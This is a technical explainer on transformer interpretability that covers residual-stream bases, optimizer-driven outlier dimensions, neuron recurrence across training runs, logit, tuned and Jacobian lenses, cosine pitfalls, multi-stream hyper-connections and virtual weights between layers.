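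The residual stream can have a statistically privileged basis and still be rotated, provided that we rotate the weights along with the activations. A privileged basis is often misread as ruling out rotation, which is true only of MLP neurons here. The rotated copy has the same outputs and no outlier dimensions. By the invariance argument, the number of outlier dimensions therefore describes one set of weights rather than the function that the model computes. It also raises the question of why training produced those weights.

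### Training with rotations built in

Rounding might still matter during training, when gradients also vary widely in size. So Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and the inverse rotation when writing to it. All layers therefore computed in the same basis, which differed from the stream's. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same basis.

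Both models reached about the same loss as the ordinary one, so a transformer evidently doesn't need special axes in the stream. If rounding favored these axes so strongly, forcing the model to do without them would probably have raised the loss.

The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in both models. But in the shared-rotation model, once the activations were rotated into the basis where the layers compute, they were as heavy-tailed as in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, they were only slightly heavy-tailed, mainly in early layers. The outliers therefore align with the coordinates of the layers' weights, and they become large only when many layers use the same coordinates.

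This suggested that the cause was Adam, the optimizer used to train these models, since it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues called the conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination and another mechanism might be involved.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If we describe the weights in rotated coordinates, the gradient rotates in the same way and so does the step. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight $i$, one of its gradient ($m_i$) and one of its squared gradient ($v_i$), and moves the weight by

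$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0). On the first step, after Adam's usual correction for starting the averages at zero, $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$ is 1 for the first weight and the second weight doesn't move, so the step is (1, 0), leaving out the factor $-\eta$. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient has the coordinates (3, 4), Adam's step becomes (1, 1), because it scales both coordinates to the same size. In the original coordinates, this step is (1.4, −0.2), which is longer than (1, 0) and points in a different direction.

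Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient coordinate, since squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Adam's updates commute with signed permutations, which reorder coordinates or flip their signs, but not with general rotations. Singh also trained transformers from starting points that computed the same function but had different query and key coordinates. The copies stayed the same up to rounding under SGD, but under Adam they diverged on the first step, and by the end of training their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56 percent in relative size.

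Changing only the optimizer is the most direct test of Adam's role in the outliers. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple, synthetic children's stories, the excess kurtosis of the stream rose above 100 with Adam. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near 0 throughout training. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so repeating the comparison in a large model would take a lot of compute.

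In that small model, the choice of optimizer clearly made the difference, but Adam isn't sufficient by itself to produce extreme outliers. He et al. kept Adam and removed the normalization layers, with some other changes to keep training stable. They measured outliers with a version of kurtosis that compares the typical sizes of the coordinates across many tokens and equals 1, not 3, when all coordinates are equally large. At 7 billion parameters, the standard design reached an average kurtosis above 600, while the modified one stayed below 10 with a similar loss. They also kept the normalization layers and ran Adam in rotated coordinates, using SOAP, an optimizer that computes a suitable rotation during training. In a 125-million-parameter model, this reduced the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. They conclude that the extreme outliers in language models come from an interaction between normalization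 and optimizers that scale each weight's update separately.

Adam may benefit from the coordinates it works in. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, though some structured rotations do no harm or even help. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models trained normally, but they rotated only the residual stream, not the axes of the MLP neurons.

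### What changes with Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. It writes the running average of the gradient as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain orthogonal directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths, and then sets all the strengths to 1. The update is $UV^\top$. If we rotate $M$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, the update rotates with it:

$$MQ = U\Sigma (Q^\top V)^\top \;\longrightarrow\; U(Q^\top V)^\top = UV^\top Q.$$

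Singh groups Muon with SGD and the older optimizer Shampoo because, for all three, rotating the coordinates rotates the updates in the same way. The updates of RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor depend on the choice of coordinate axes, as Adam's do.

Models trained with Muon may still have outlier dimensions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically use Muon only for matrices inside the network and keep Adam for the embeddings and biases. Adam can therefore still introduce a preference for certain axes of the residual stream through the embeddings. This matters for current systems because Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of Muon.

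Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each:

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 |
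| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus a single-gain RMSNorm and a trainable matrix next to the embeddings | 0.04 |

Switching to Muon in the usual way hardly helped. Models with only one of the two architectural changes had values of about 67 and 703, so eliminating the outliers took both changes. The complete recipe still worked when the researchers extended training to a trillion tokens. Many attention heads in that model still focused on the first token, a behavior that earlier researchers had suspected of causing the outliers.

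Using Muon only for fine-tuning has no consistent effect on activation kurtosis. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and nearly the same on the other two. The type of attention also matters. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a kurtosis below 10 in models such as Mamba that avoid standard softmax attention, and spikes above 30 in Qwen2.5, which uses it. The optimizer is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has outlier dimensions, and it's easy enough to measure them in the checkpoint itself.

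Finding an outlier dimension justifies investigating that coordinate in that checkpoint. Outliers also matter in practice because they make rounding to a few bits harder and can dominate the cosine between two activations. But we can't tell from a coordinate's size what it represents, or whether it represents any one thing. For example, a coordinate that was large on every token would carry very little information about the text.

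### Neurons that recur between training runs

Li, Yosinski and colleagues were among the first to ask whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons, in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They tried to match neurons one to one, one to many and many to many. The last two kinds of match are needed because two networks can represent the same low-dimensional subspace with different neurons. Gurnee and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not identical basis vectors.

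*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for single neurons or small groups in one network that correspond to neurons in another, and found almost none, even in layers close to the input or output. Layers near the output were similar only as a whole. The paper attributes this similarity to the layers having to produce similar outputs.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) showed in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that the choice of neurons as a basis matters, though these results might suggest otherwise. They took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy and randomly rotated the values that one layer passes to its nonlinear function. They then froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated this layer by layer. Retraining couldn't make up for the rotations, and the final network did about as badly as one whose frozen layers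 had never been trained.

They also compared the neurons of separately trained classifiers after finding the best one-to-one matching. The match hardly improved as the networks became wider, and at all but the smallest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. So an image classifier needs suitable axes, but many different sets will work. Copying the first two blocks from one model to another and freezing them made the neurons in the remaining layers much more alike, which suggests that early layers influence which axes later layers use.

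The 1 to 5 percent of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in several GPT-2 runs are therefore an exception. These neurons activate rarely but strongly, as we would expect if each responded to one specific thing, and most have a clear interpretation. One activates in medical texts, and another almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A third makes the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. In the follow-up by Nandan and colleagues, removing the recurring neurons significantly increased the model's loss.

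It therefore makes sense to study individual MLP neurons within one model, because the computation treats each neuron separately. Findings about a neuron may not carry over to another training run. Recurrence across runs is a reason to study a neuron first, but a neuron that doesn't recur may be just as important to its own model.

### Partially canonical axes in the residual stream

De Varda and colleagues tested for recurrence in the residual stream, where the architecture gives much less reason to expect it. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families, ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another that correlated with it most on some of the sentences, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations. A rotation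 preserves all distances between activations, so any drop in correlation must come from the loss of the original axes.

With Pythia-160M as the reference, the mean correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Rotation lowered the correlation for all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Another Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed, matched the reference better than average, at 0.30, but rotation reduced its score by a similar amount.

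The effect is consistent but small. Even on the original axes, the best counterpart accounts for only about 7 percent of a coordinate's variance (a correlation of 0.27). Most of this match survives a random rotation, so it comes from similarities in the overall arrangement of the activations. The average could result from all coordinates matching slightly better than chance, or from a few matching very well and the rest not at all.

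De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gives the best match, again scoring it on new sentences. This rotation did far better than the original axes for every model. They call the original axes "partially canonical" because those axes match better than a random rotation but worse than the optimized one.

Training produces most of the effect. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, the gap rose from about 0.003 before training, which isn't distinguishable from zero, to 0.014 at the end. Much of the increase came after the first 60 billion tokens.

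The original axes also lined up slightly better with linguistic properties than rotated axes did. De Varda and colleagues correlated single coordinates with labels for grammatical correctness and ratings of how pleasant or how visual a word is, among other things. The original axes' average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. This is a reason not to dismiss single coordinates entirely, but the best rotation again did much better. Fitting a direction to a grammatical rule is therefore a better way to learn how the stream represents it than looking through the coordinates one by one.

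*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) used a different method and found even less agreement. Oskin trained 12-layer GPT-2-type models and aligned two of them by the directions they use to predict tokens. In the earlier layers, where the models process concepts before settling on a prediction, their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations into the stream before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. These comparisons might not detect a preference as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues measured.

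### What contravariance theory predicts

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a mathematical reason why separately trained networks might learn the same neurons. They argue that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to be alike. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual coordinates match apart from their order and scale. Their first theorem is that weak alignment in two adjacent layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one, for all the neurons the task uses.

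A small example shows why. Suppose that two neurons in network A compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. Network B has the same inputs to its neurons except for a 45-degree rotation, so its neurons compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

Before the ReLU, a linear map turns one network's values into the other's. After the ReLU, A's outputs have kinks where $z_1$ or $z_2$ is zero, and B's have kinks along the two diagonals. A linear map applied to the outputs can't move these kinks, so the next layers can also agree up to a linear map only if the two networks' neurons had the same axes before the ReLU.

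The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of neurons that match. If a layer has $d$ neurons, and any network of this design needs at least $m$ to solve the task equally well, then at least $m/d$ of the neurons have a counterpart. If a layer has 4,000 neurons and the task requires 3,000, at least 75 percent match. A second theorem extends the result to earlier layers. If two networks without redundant neurons agree at a late layer, the neurons in the layers before it also match, apart from rare exceptions.

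Yamins and Nayebi derive shared axes for a transformer's MLP neurons. They derive a similar correspondence for its attention heads, up to changes of coordinates inside each head. They derive only weak alignment for the residual stream, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time.

Yamins and Nayebi think $m/d$ is often moderate or high in real networks, which would imply that many MLP neurons recur, but few did in GPT-2. This doesn't refute the theorems, because GPT-2 may have many redundant neurons, its training runs may not match closely enough even up to a linear map, and the main proofs cover ReLU and its smooth relative softplus, not GPT-2's GELU. But as long as nobody knows $m$ for a real language model, we can't use the theory to determine whether a particular neuron has a counterpart in another model.

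In the residual stream, however, de Varda and colleagues found a slight agreement that the theory doesn't predict. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because something else in training could still favor matching axes even though the theorem doesn't require them. They suggest that Adam is responsible, because it scales each output weight of an MLP neuron separately. If a coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few neurons, it could take on their response pattern, and those neurons may recur across models. They haven't tested this. One test would be to repeat their comparison on models trained with SGD, where the advantage of the original axes should disappear if the explanation is right.

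## Comparing directions between layers of one model

The axes of the residual stream may be arbitrary, but all layers of a model share them. We can therefore take a direction that layer 3 writes and a direction that layer 20 reads, and ask what angle they form. The cosine of this angle doesn't depend on our choice of coordinates, because of two properties of the architecture that we have already met:

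1. The skip connection copies the stream unchanged, so a function-preserving change of coordinates must be the same at every depth.
2. Normalization allows only orthogonal changes, which preserve angles, apart from one overall scale.

### Testing the premises

Suppose we rotate the stream by $Q_\ell$ before a layer and by a different rotation, $Q_{\ell+1}$, after it. We can rotate what the layer writes by multiplying its write matrix by $Q_{\ell+1}$. But the copied part of the stream arrives as $Q_\ell x$, and the next layer needs $Q_{\ell+1}x$. The layer would have to add the difference, $(Q_{\ell+1}-Q_\ell)x$, but it can't do this exactly because it receives $x$ only after normalization has removed its length.

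The first premise fails once the skip path has matrices of its own. In the modified architecture that van Nierop considers, a layer computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = G_\ell x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad\text{with}\qquad G_\ell \to Q_{\ell+1} G_\ell Q_\ell^\top$$

under a change of coordinates. An ordinary transformer has $G_\ell = I$ everywhere. With trainable skip matrices, a feature could have the coordinates (1, 0) at two layers, and turning the axes of the later layer by 90 degrees would change the second pair to (0, 1). The cosine would drop from 1 to 0 although the model computes the same function. To compare the two directions, we first have to multiply the earlier one by all the skip matrices in between, which gives (0, 1) and restores the cosine of 1. The independent-rotation models of Elhage and colleagues don't have this problem, because their rotations sit between the layers and the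 stream and leave the skip path alone.

The second premise matters most when we compare two directions that layers write. If the stream allowed any invertible map, we could stretch one axis and change the angle between them. The dot product between a direction that one layer writes and a direction that another reads would survive even that, since the read matrix undoes whatever we do to the write matrix. (Virtual weights rely on this.)

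In practice, the normalization gains are the most likely source of mistakes. A row $w$ of a read matrix acts on the stream after normalization has multiplied each coordinate by its gain, so the layer responds to the direction $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,w$. For example, suppose layer 20 has the row (1, 1) and the gains (4, 1), and layer 3 writes the vector (0, 1). The raw cosine is 0.71, but folding in the gains changes the row to (4, 1) and lowers the cosine to 0.24. Comparing two read directions from different layers also requires this correction, because each layer has its own gains. In a LayerNorm model, we also have to remove the part of each read direction that points along (1, 1, ..., 1), because LayerNorm removes that component from the stream before the layer reads it.

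The argument applies only to the stream. We can choose the order of the neurons and the coordinates inside attention heads separately in each layer, so neuron 300 in layer 3 has no special relation to neuron 300 in layer 20. We can still compare how these parts act on the stream, using the vector that each neuron writes to it or the product $W_O W_V$ of each head, which maps one stream vector to another.

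In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) use the coupling between layers to train models faster. Their optimizer, also called ARO, computes each weight update in rotated coordinates, and they report that sharing one rotation among several layers improves performance and saves computation. This is only indirect evidence that the layers share a frame, and it doesn't show what any direction represents.

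### The same direction can change its meaning

Directions in different layers can have a well-defined angle between them without a shared meaning. Suppose that layer 3 represents "this text is French" along a direction $a$, with strength 3. A later layer can read $3a$ from the residual stream and add $-3a + 3b$, which moves the information to $b$. A probe along $a$ then no longer detects French, although the model still represents it. Another layer could reuse $a$ for, say, the tense of a verb. The cosine between layer 3's direction for French and the later direction for tense would be exactly 1, even though the features are unrelated.

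The architecture permits all of this, but we have to test whether trained models do it. The simplest test is to take a direction whose meaning we know at the end of the model and look for it in earlier layers.

### The logit lens

The unembedding gives every token a direction in the final layer's stream. The logit lens applies the same final steps to a middle layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell).$$

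The logit lens skips all the remaining layers. The final stream is $x_\ell$ plus everything that later layers add, and the lens sets those additions to zero. If the middle layers already use the output directions, the result should be a rough version of the final prediction.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on GPT-2, in which the predictions decoded from successive layers with the logit lens converged fairly steadily to the model's final prediction. It also reports that the method fails in some other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a sensible guess at the next token.

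The logit lens can systematically favor certain tokens even where its output looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the final layer's averaged predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

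One possible cause is that the later layers add roughly the same vector to every activation. The model can rely on that vector as a constant, but the lens leaves it out. The other possible cause, which matters more for comparing directions between layers, is that the middle layers represent the same content in different directions.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix and a constant vector for each layer:

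$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The target is the model's prediction rather than the correct next token, so training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens across the models they tested, with much less bias. The tuned lens also did better in uses they hadn't trained it for. With each lens, they counted how many layers Pythia 12B needs before its top answer to a question stops changing, and correlated this with how late in training the model had settled on that answer. If both measure difficulty, the correlation should be positive. On a test of whether two questions are paraphrases,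 the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens did better on eight of 11 tasks.

Tuned lens results for newer models depend on the architecture. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that on geography prompts, the tuned lens raised the lens score at the last layer of a Qwen model from 0.002 to 0.576. It also raised the score at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.260 to 0.698, but didn't fix Gemma's last layer.

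*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that early layers are further from the output in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, although we might expect them to be closer. Tuned lenses had larger errors in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, which share the matrix, than in those of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-8B, which don't. The two Qwen models also differ in size, but a comparison of OLMo models gave the same result. Sharing the matrix can't be the whole reason the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo, because the lens works better on GPT-2, which also shares it.

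The tuned lens's advantage may come from the constant $b_\ell$ alone, so it isn't a reliable measure of how far the directions have turned between a layer and the output. A lens that predicted the same common words for every activation would beat a badly biased one.

### How far token directions turn between layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, checked this on Anthropic's Claude models. In the first third of the layers, the token directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens had a cosine of about 0.9. Without the tuned lens's constant term, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts, so at these depths the tuned lens's advantage came from that term, which doesn't depend on the input. This doesn't prove that the early layers use the output directions. Belrose and colleagues start the training of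 $A_\ell$ at the identity matrix, and the matrix may stay there only because changing it wouldn't lower the training loss.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues propose a lens that doesn't learn from the final predictions. It asks how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final stream at that position and later ones, and averages the answer over a thousand texts:

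$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\quad t' \ge t, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(x_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\big).$$

The Jacobian lens is named after its matrix of derivatives, $J_\ell$. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases one token's score, on average over contexts, at the current position or a later one. Because the layers share the residual stream's coordinates, we can measure the angle between this direction and the same token's direction at the output.

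In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between the two directions rises from near zero at about 38 percent of the model's depth to around 0.7 at 58 percent, and approaches 1 in the last few layers. An average cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the output directions work well in the last layers but only roughly in the middle ones. The near-zero values in the first third are harder to interpret, because all three lenses produce noise there and the Jacobian lens's directions collapse into a small subspace.

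The remaining angle affects what the lenses show. On a prompt where the model has to get from Mars to the answer "red," the Jacobian lens shows "color," then "Mars," then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red," but only word fragments below 58 percent depth. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent depth onward and mostly misses the step through Mars. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewards predicting the final answer from any clues in the activation.

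Intervention experiments support the same conclusion. On questions that require an intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for that step from the residual stream changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Belrose and colleagues had found that directions that strongly influence the tuned lens also influence the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The two results are compatible because the tuned lens can use directions that matter to the model and still miss others that matter more.

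Tests suggest that later layers use these directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads also copy them from one token position to another with little change, which is easy to test because a head's input and output lie in the same stream. When researchers inserted a concept, the model reported it 54 percent of the time, but only 9 percent of the time after they turned off the top 1 percent of these heads. Turning off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate. However, the directions in these tests come from a separate $J_\ell$ for each layer, so the results show that each layer has directions with a wide influence, not that one fixed direction works at every depth.

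*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps one direction fixed. For each prompt, Guda used the output direction of the token that the model ends up predicting, and measured the residual stream at every layer relative to it, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Any change with depth then comes from the activations and not from a moving reference. However, a weak signal in an early layer could mean either that the model hasn't computed the answer yet or that it represents the answer in another direction. Guda also found that the large part of the stream that barely affects the next token's score is still necessary for generating text, and a lens built on output directions reveals little about that part.

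### Moving a probe or a steering vector to another layer

A feature can keep its direction and still become harder to detect, because the stream tends to get longer with depth. For example, if every layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to the stream, the stream has length 4 after 16 layers and length 8 after 64. A feature of length 2 that no layer overwrites is half as long as the stream after 16 layers and a quarter as long after 64. After normalization its signal has halved, so a probe with a fixed threshold may miss it. A steering vector would need to be twice as long to have the same relative size. A change of coordinates can't remove this growth, because we can rescale the stream only by one number for the whole network, which leaves the ratio between the lengths at two layers unchanged.

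Belrose and colleagues tested transfer by training a tuned lens on each layer of Pythia 12B and using it on all the others. Prediction error usually increased modestly for nearby layers and more for distant ones. The increase closely tracked how much the covariance of the activations (how their coordinates vary together) differed between the two layers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between error and covariance similarity. They corrected for differences in activation length, so longer activations alone don't explain the differences between layers.

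A few coordinates of Pythia 12B become very large early in the model. Lenses trained on layers after that point also transferred worse to the layers before it than lenses trained before it did to the layers after. A likely reason is that a lens can come to depend on a coordinate being large, and fails on layers where it isn't.

A small change in layer can greatly change how well steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the best layer for steering Gemma-2-2B on analogies was layer 24. Steering at layer 21, which the tuned lens recommended, had 8 percent of the effect. The logit lens picked the best layer or one close to it for four of five kinds of task. According to the paper, this is because the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses, while the tuned lens finds information that is present but still needs a translation step that steering doesn't include.

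These results are a reason to retest any probe or steering vector at the layer where we want to use it, but they don't show that the original feature is absent there. To find out whether it is present, we could train a new probe at that layer, check that it detects the same thing on new texts, and then measure its angle to the original direction. Matching SAE features between layers does this for many features at once.

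### High cosines between unrelated vectors

The cosine is the natural measure in a shared frame, but a high value often has a dull explanation. Consider four activations:

$$(10, 1, 0),\quad (10, -1, 0),\quad (10, 0, 1),\quad (10, 0, -1).$$

The first and third activations share only the coordinate that is the same in all four, yet their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. The first and second are opposites apart from that coordinate, and their cosine is still 0.98. Centering means subtracting the average activation, here (10, 0, 0), before computing the cosine, and it changes the two values to 0 and −1. When we compare two layers, we need to center each one with its own average.

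A single outlier dimension can dominate the cosine even in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Two vectors with 400 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1 have a cosine close to zero. If we give both of them one more coordinate with the value 20, their dot product rises by 400 and the squared length of each goes from 400 to 800, so the cosine rises to about 0.5. Centering removes this coordinate if it is 20 for every token, but has no effect if it is 20 for half of the tokens and −20 for the other half, because its average is already zero. The cosine between unrelated activations is then about 0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether their outlier coordinates have the same sign.

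This happens in Pythia 12B, where two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on, even though computing a covariance already involves centering. Belrose and colleagues had to remove these dimensions before they could see that the activations drift smoothly with depth. Removing an outlier as a direction found from the data is safer than deleting a numbered coordinate, because a rotated copy of the model spreads the same outlier over many coordinates. The result of scaling every coordinate to equal variance also depends on the rotation, unlike that of centering.

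The skip connection by itself produces high cosines between a token's activations at different layers. If the activation is (10, 0) at one layer and the next few layers add (0, 3), the new activation is (10, 3), and its cosine with the old one is 0.96. Most of that similarity comes from copying, so to learn what the layers did, we have to look at the (0, 3) they added.

Centering also doesn't show which part of a vector affects the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made a vector for each of many concepts by asking Claude about it and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part built from a few of the Jacobian lens's directions and a remainder. The first part held 6 to 7 percent of the squared length. But when they used it to replace the concept that the model was about to name, the new concept reached the top five outputs in 59 percent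 of trials, against 5 percent for the remainder at equal strength. Two vectors could therefore have a cosine of 0.86 even if they were opposite in the 7 percent of their squared length that determines the model's output and identical in the rest.

### Models with several residual streams

Some recent models no longer have a single residual stream. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams, and Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, developed a more stable version at the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses it with four streams, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model with a modified form. If $X$ has one row for each stream, a layer computes

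$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell + (H^{\text{post}}_\ell)^\top F_\ell\big(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\big).$$

The layer reads a sum of the streams weighted by $H^{\text{pre}}$ and writes its output to all of them in proportions given by $H^{\text{post}}$. The square matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams along the skip path. The model computes all three partly from the current token.

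The skip path is no longer the identity, which looks like the case where the shared frame breaks down. But $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes whole streams and leaves the coordinates within them alone. A rotation acts on $X$ from the other side, and the two don't interfere:

$$H^{\text{res}}(XQ^\top) = (H^{\text{res}}X)\,Q^\top.$$

All streams must also share the same rotation, because every layer takes their sum as input. The cosine between a direction at layer 3 and one at layer 20 is therefore still well defined.

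With multiple streams, the strength at which a vector reaches a later layer can vary. Suppose layer 3 writes only to stream 1, layer 20 reads only from stream 2, and the mixing between them passes a quarter of stream 1 to stream 2. Layer 20 then receives layer 3's vector in its original direction but at a quarter of its strength. This factor depends on both layers and on the token, whereas in an ordinary transformer it is always 1 before normalization.

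The older hyper-connections put no limit on this factor. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that the combined mixing matrices could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. Their version requires the entries of $H^{\text{res}}$ to be nonnegative and every row and column to add up to 1, so the skip path copies the average of the streams unchanged, as an ordinary transformer does with its single stream.

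The number of a stream, however, can be as arbitrary as the number of a neuron. We can reorder the streams differently at each layer and adjust $H^{\text{res}}$ to compensate, since reordering its rows and columns doesn't violate its constraint. "Stream 2" refers to the same stream only across a range of layers where the mixing matrix is close to the identity.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found such a range in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. Replacing the mixing matrices with the identity raised the model's perplexity by only 1.9 percent in layers 22 to 42, but by 41 percent in layers 0 to 21. However, using the same average matrix for every token at each place raised it by only 0.2 percent. For this model, we could therefore follow a direction through the early layers with fixed mixing weights and lose little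 accuracy.

Layers in the first half of the model usually read mainly from streams 0 and 1, and layers in the second half from streams 2 and 3. An early layer can therefore write exactly along a direction that a late layer reads and still have little direct effect on it, if the write goes mainly to a stream that the late layer mostly ignores.

The streams also hold different content. They start out as identical copies, and after the first layer the average cosine between them is 0.404. The formula doesn't include centering, so a shared mean could account for some of that similarity. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adds that similar streams need not be interchangeable, and that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) adapts one method, the logit lens, by applying it to each stream separately. It also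 cuts off one stream at a time and measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes.

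## Reading the weights that connect one layer to another

To find out whether layer 3 influences layer 20, we can compare what layer 3 writes to the residual stream with what layer 20 reads from it. We can use dot products for this, but not an entry-by-entry comparison of the two weight matrices, because rotating the stream changes the entries and leaves the dot products the same. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 writes the vector (3, 4) and a neuron in layer 20 reads along (4, 3). Their dot product is 24. If we rotate the axes until the first one points along (3, 4), the vectors become (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4), and their dot product is still 24.

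The same holds for whole matrices. A rotation $Q$ turns $W_{\text{write}}$ into $QW_{\text{write}}$ and $W_{\text{read}}$ into $W_{\text{read}}Q^\top$, so their product becomes

$$\begin{aligned}(W_{\text{read}}Q^\top)(QW_{\text{write}}) &= W_{\text{read}}(Q^\top Q)W_{\text{write}}\\ &= W_{\text{read}}W_{\text{write}}.\end{aligned}$$

### Virtual weights

In their framework for transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights, because they act like weights that connect the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them. If both layers are MLPs, the entry in row 12 and column 300 tells us how much one unit of activation in neuron 300 of the earlier layer adds to the input of neuron 12 in the later one. (We first have to multiply the later layer's normalization gains into its read matrix.)

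The product still depends on some arbitrary choices. Reordering the neurons of either layer reorders its rows or columns. In a gated MLP, we can double a neuron's activation and halve the vector it writes, which reduces a virtual weight of 24 to 12 without affecting the model. In a model with normalization, we can multiply everything that the embeddings and layers write by 10, which makes every virtual weight ten times as large. So a virtual weight of 24 is neither large nor small in itself. It is safer to compare contributions to the same target, where a contribution is the source's activation times the virtual weight.

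Virtual weights also leave out much of what happens between the layers. Normalization divides the stream by a number that varies from token to token, so the same write has less effect where the stream is long. Layers in between can respond to the write and pass on something else, or delete it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of deletion in MLP neurons whose read and write vectors point in nearly opposite directions. If such a neuron in layer 10 removes the vector (3, 4), layer 20 receives none of it, but the virtual weight is still 24.

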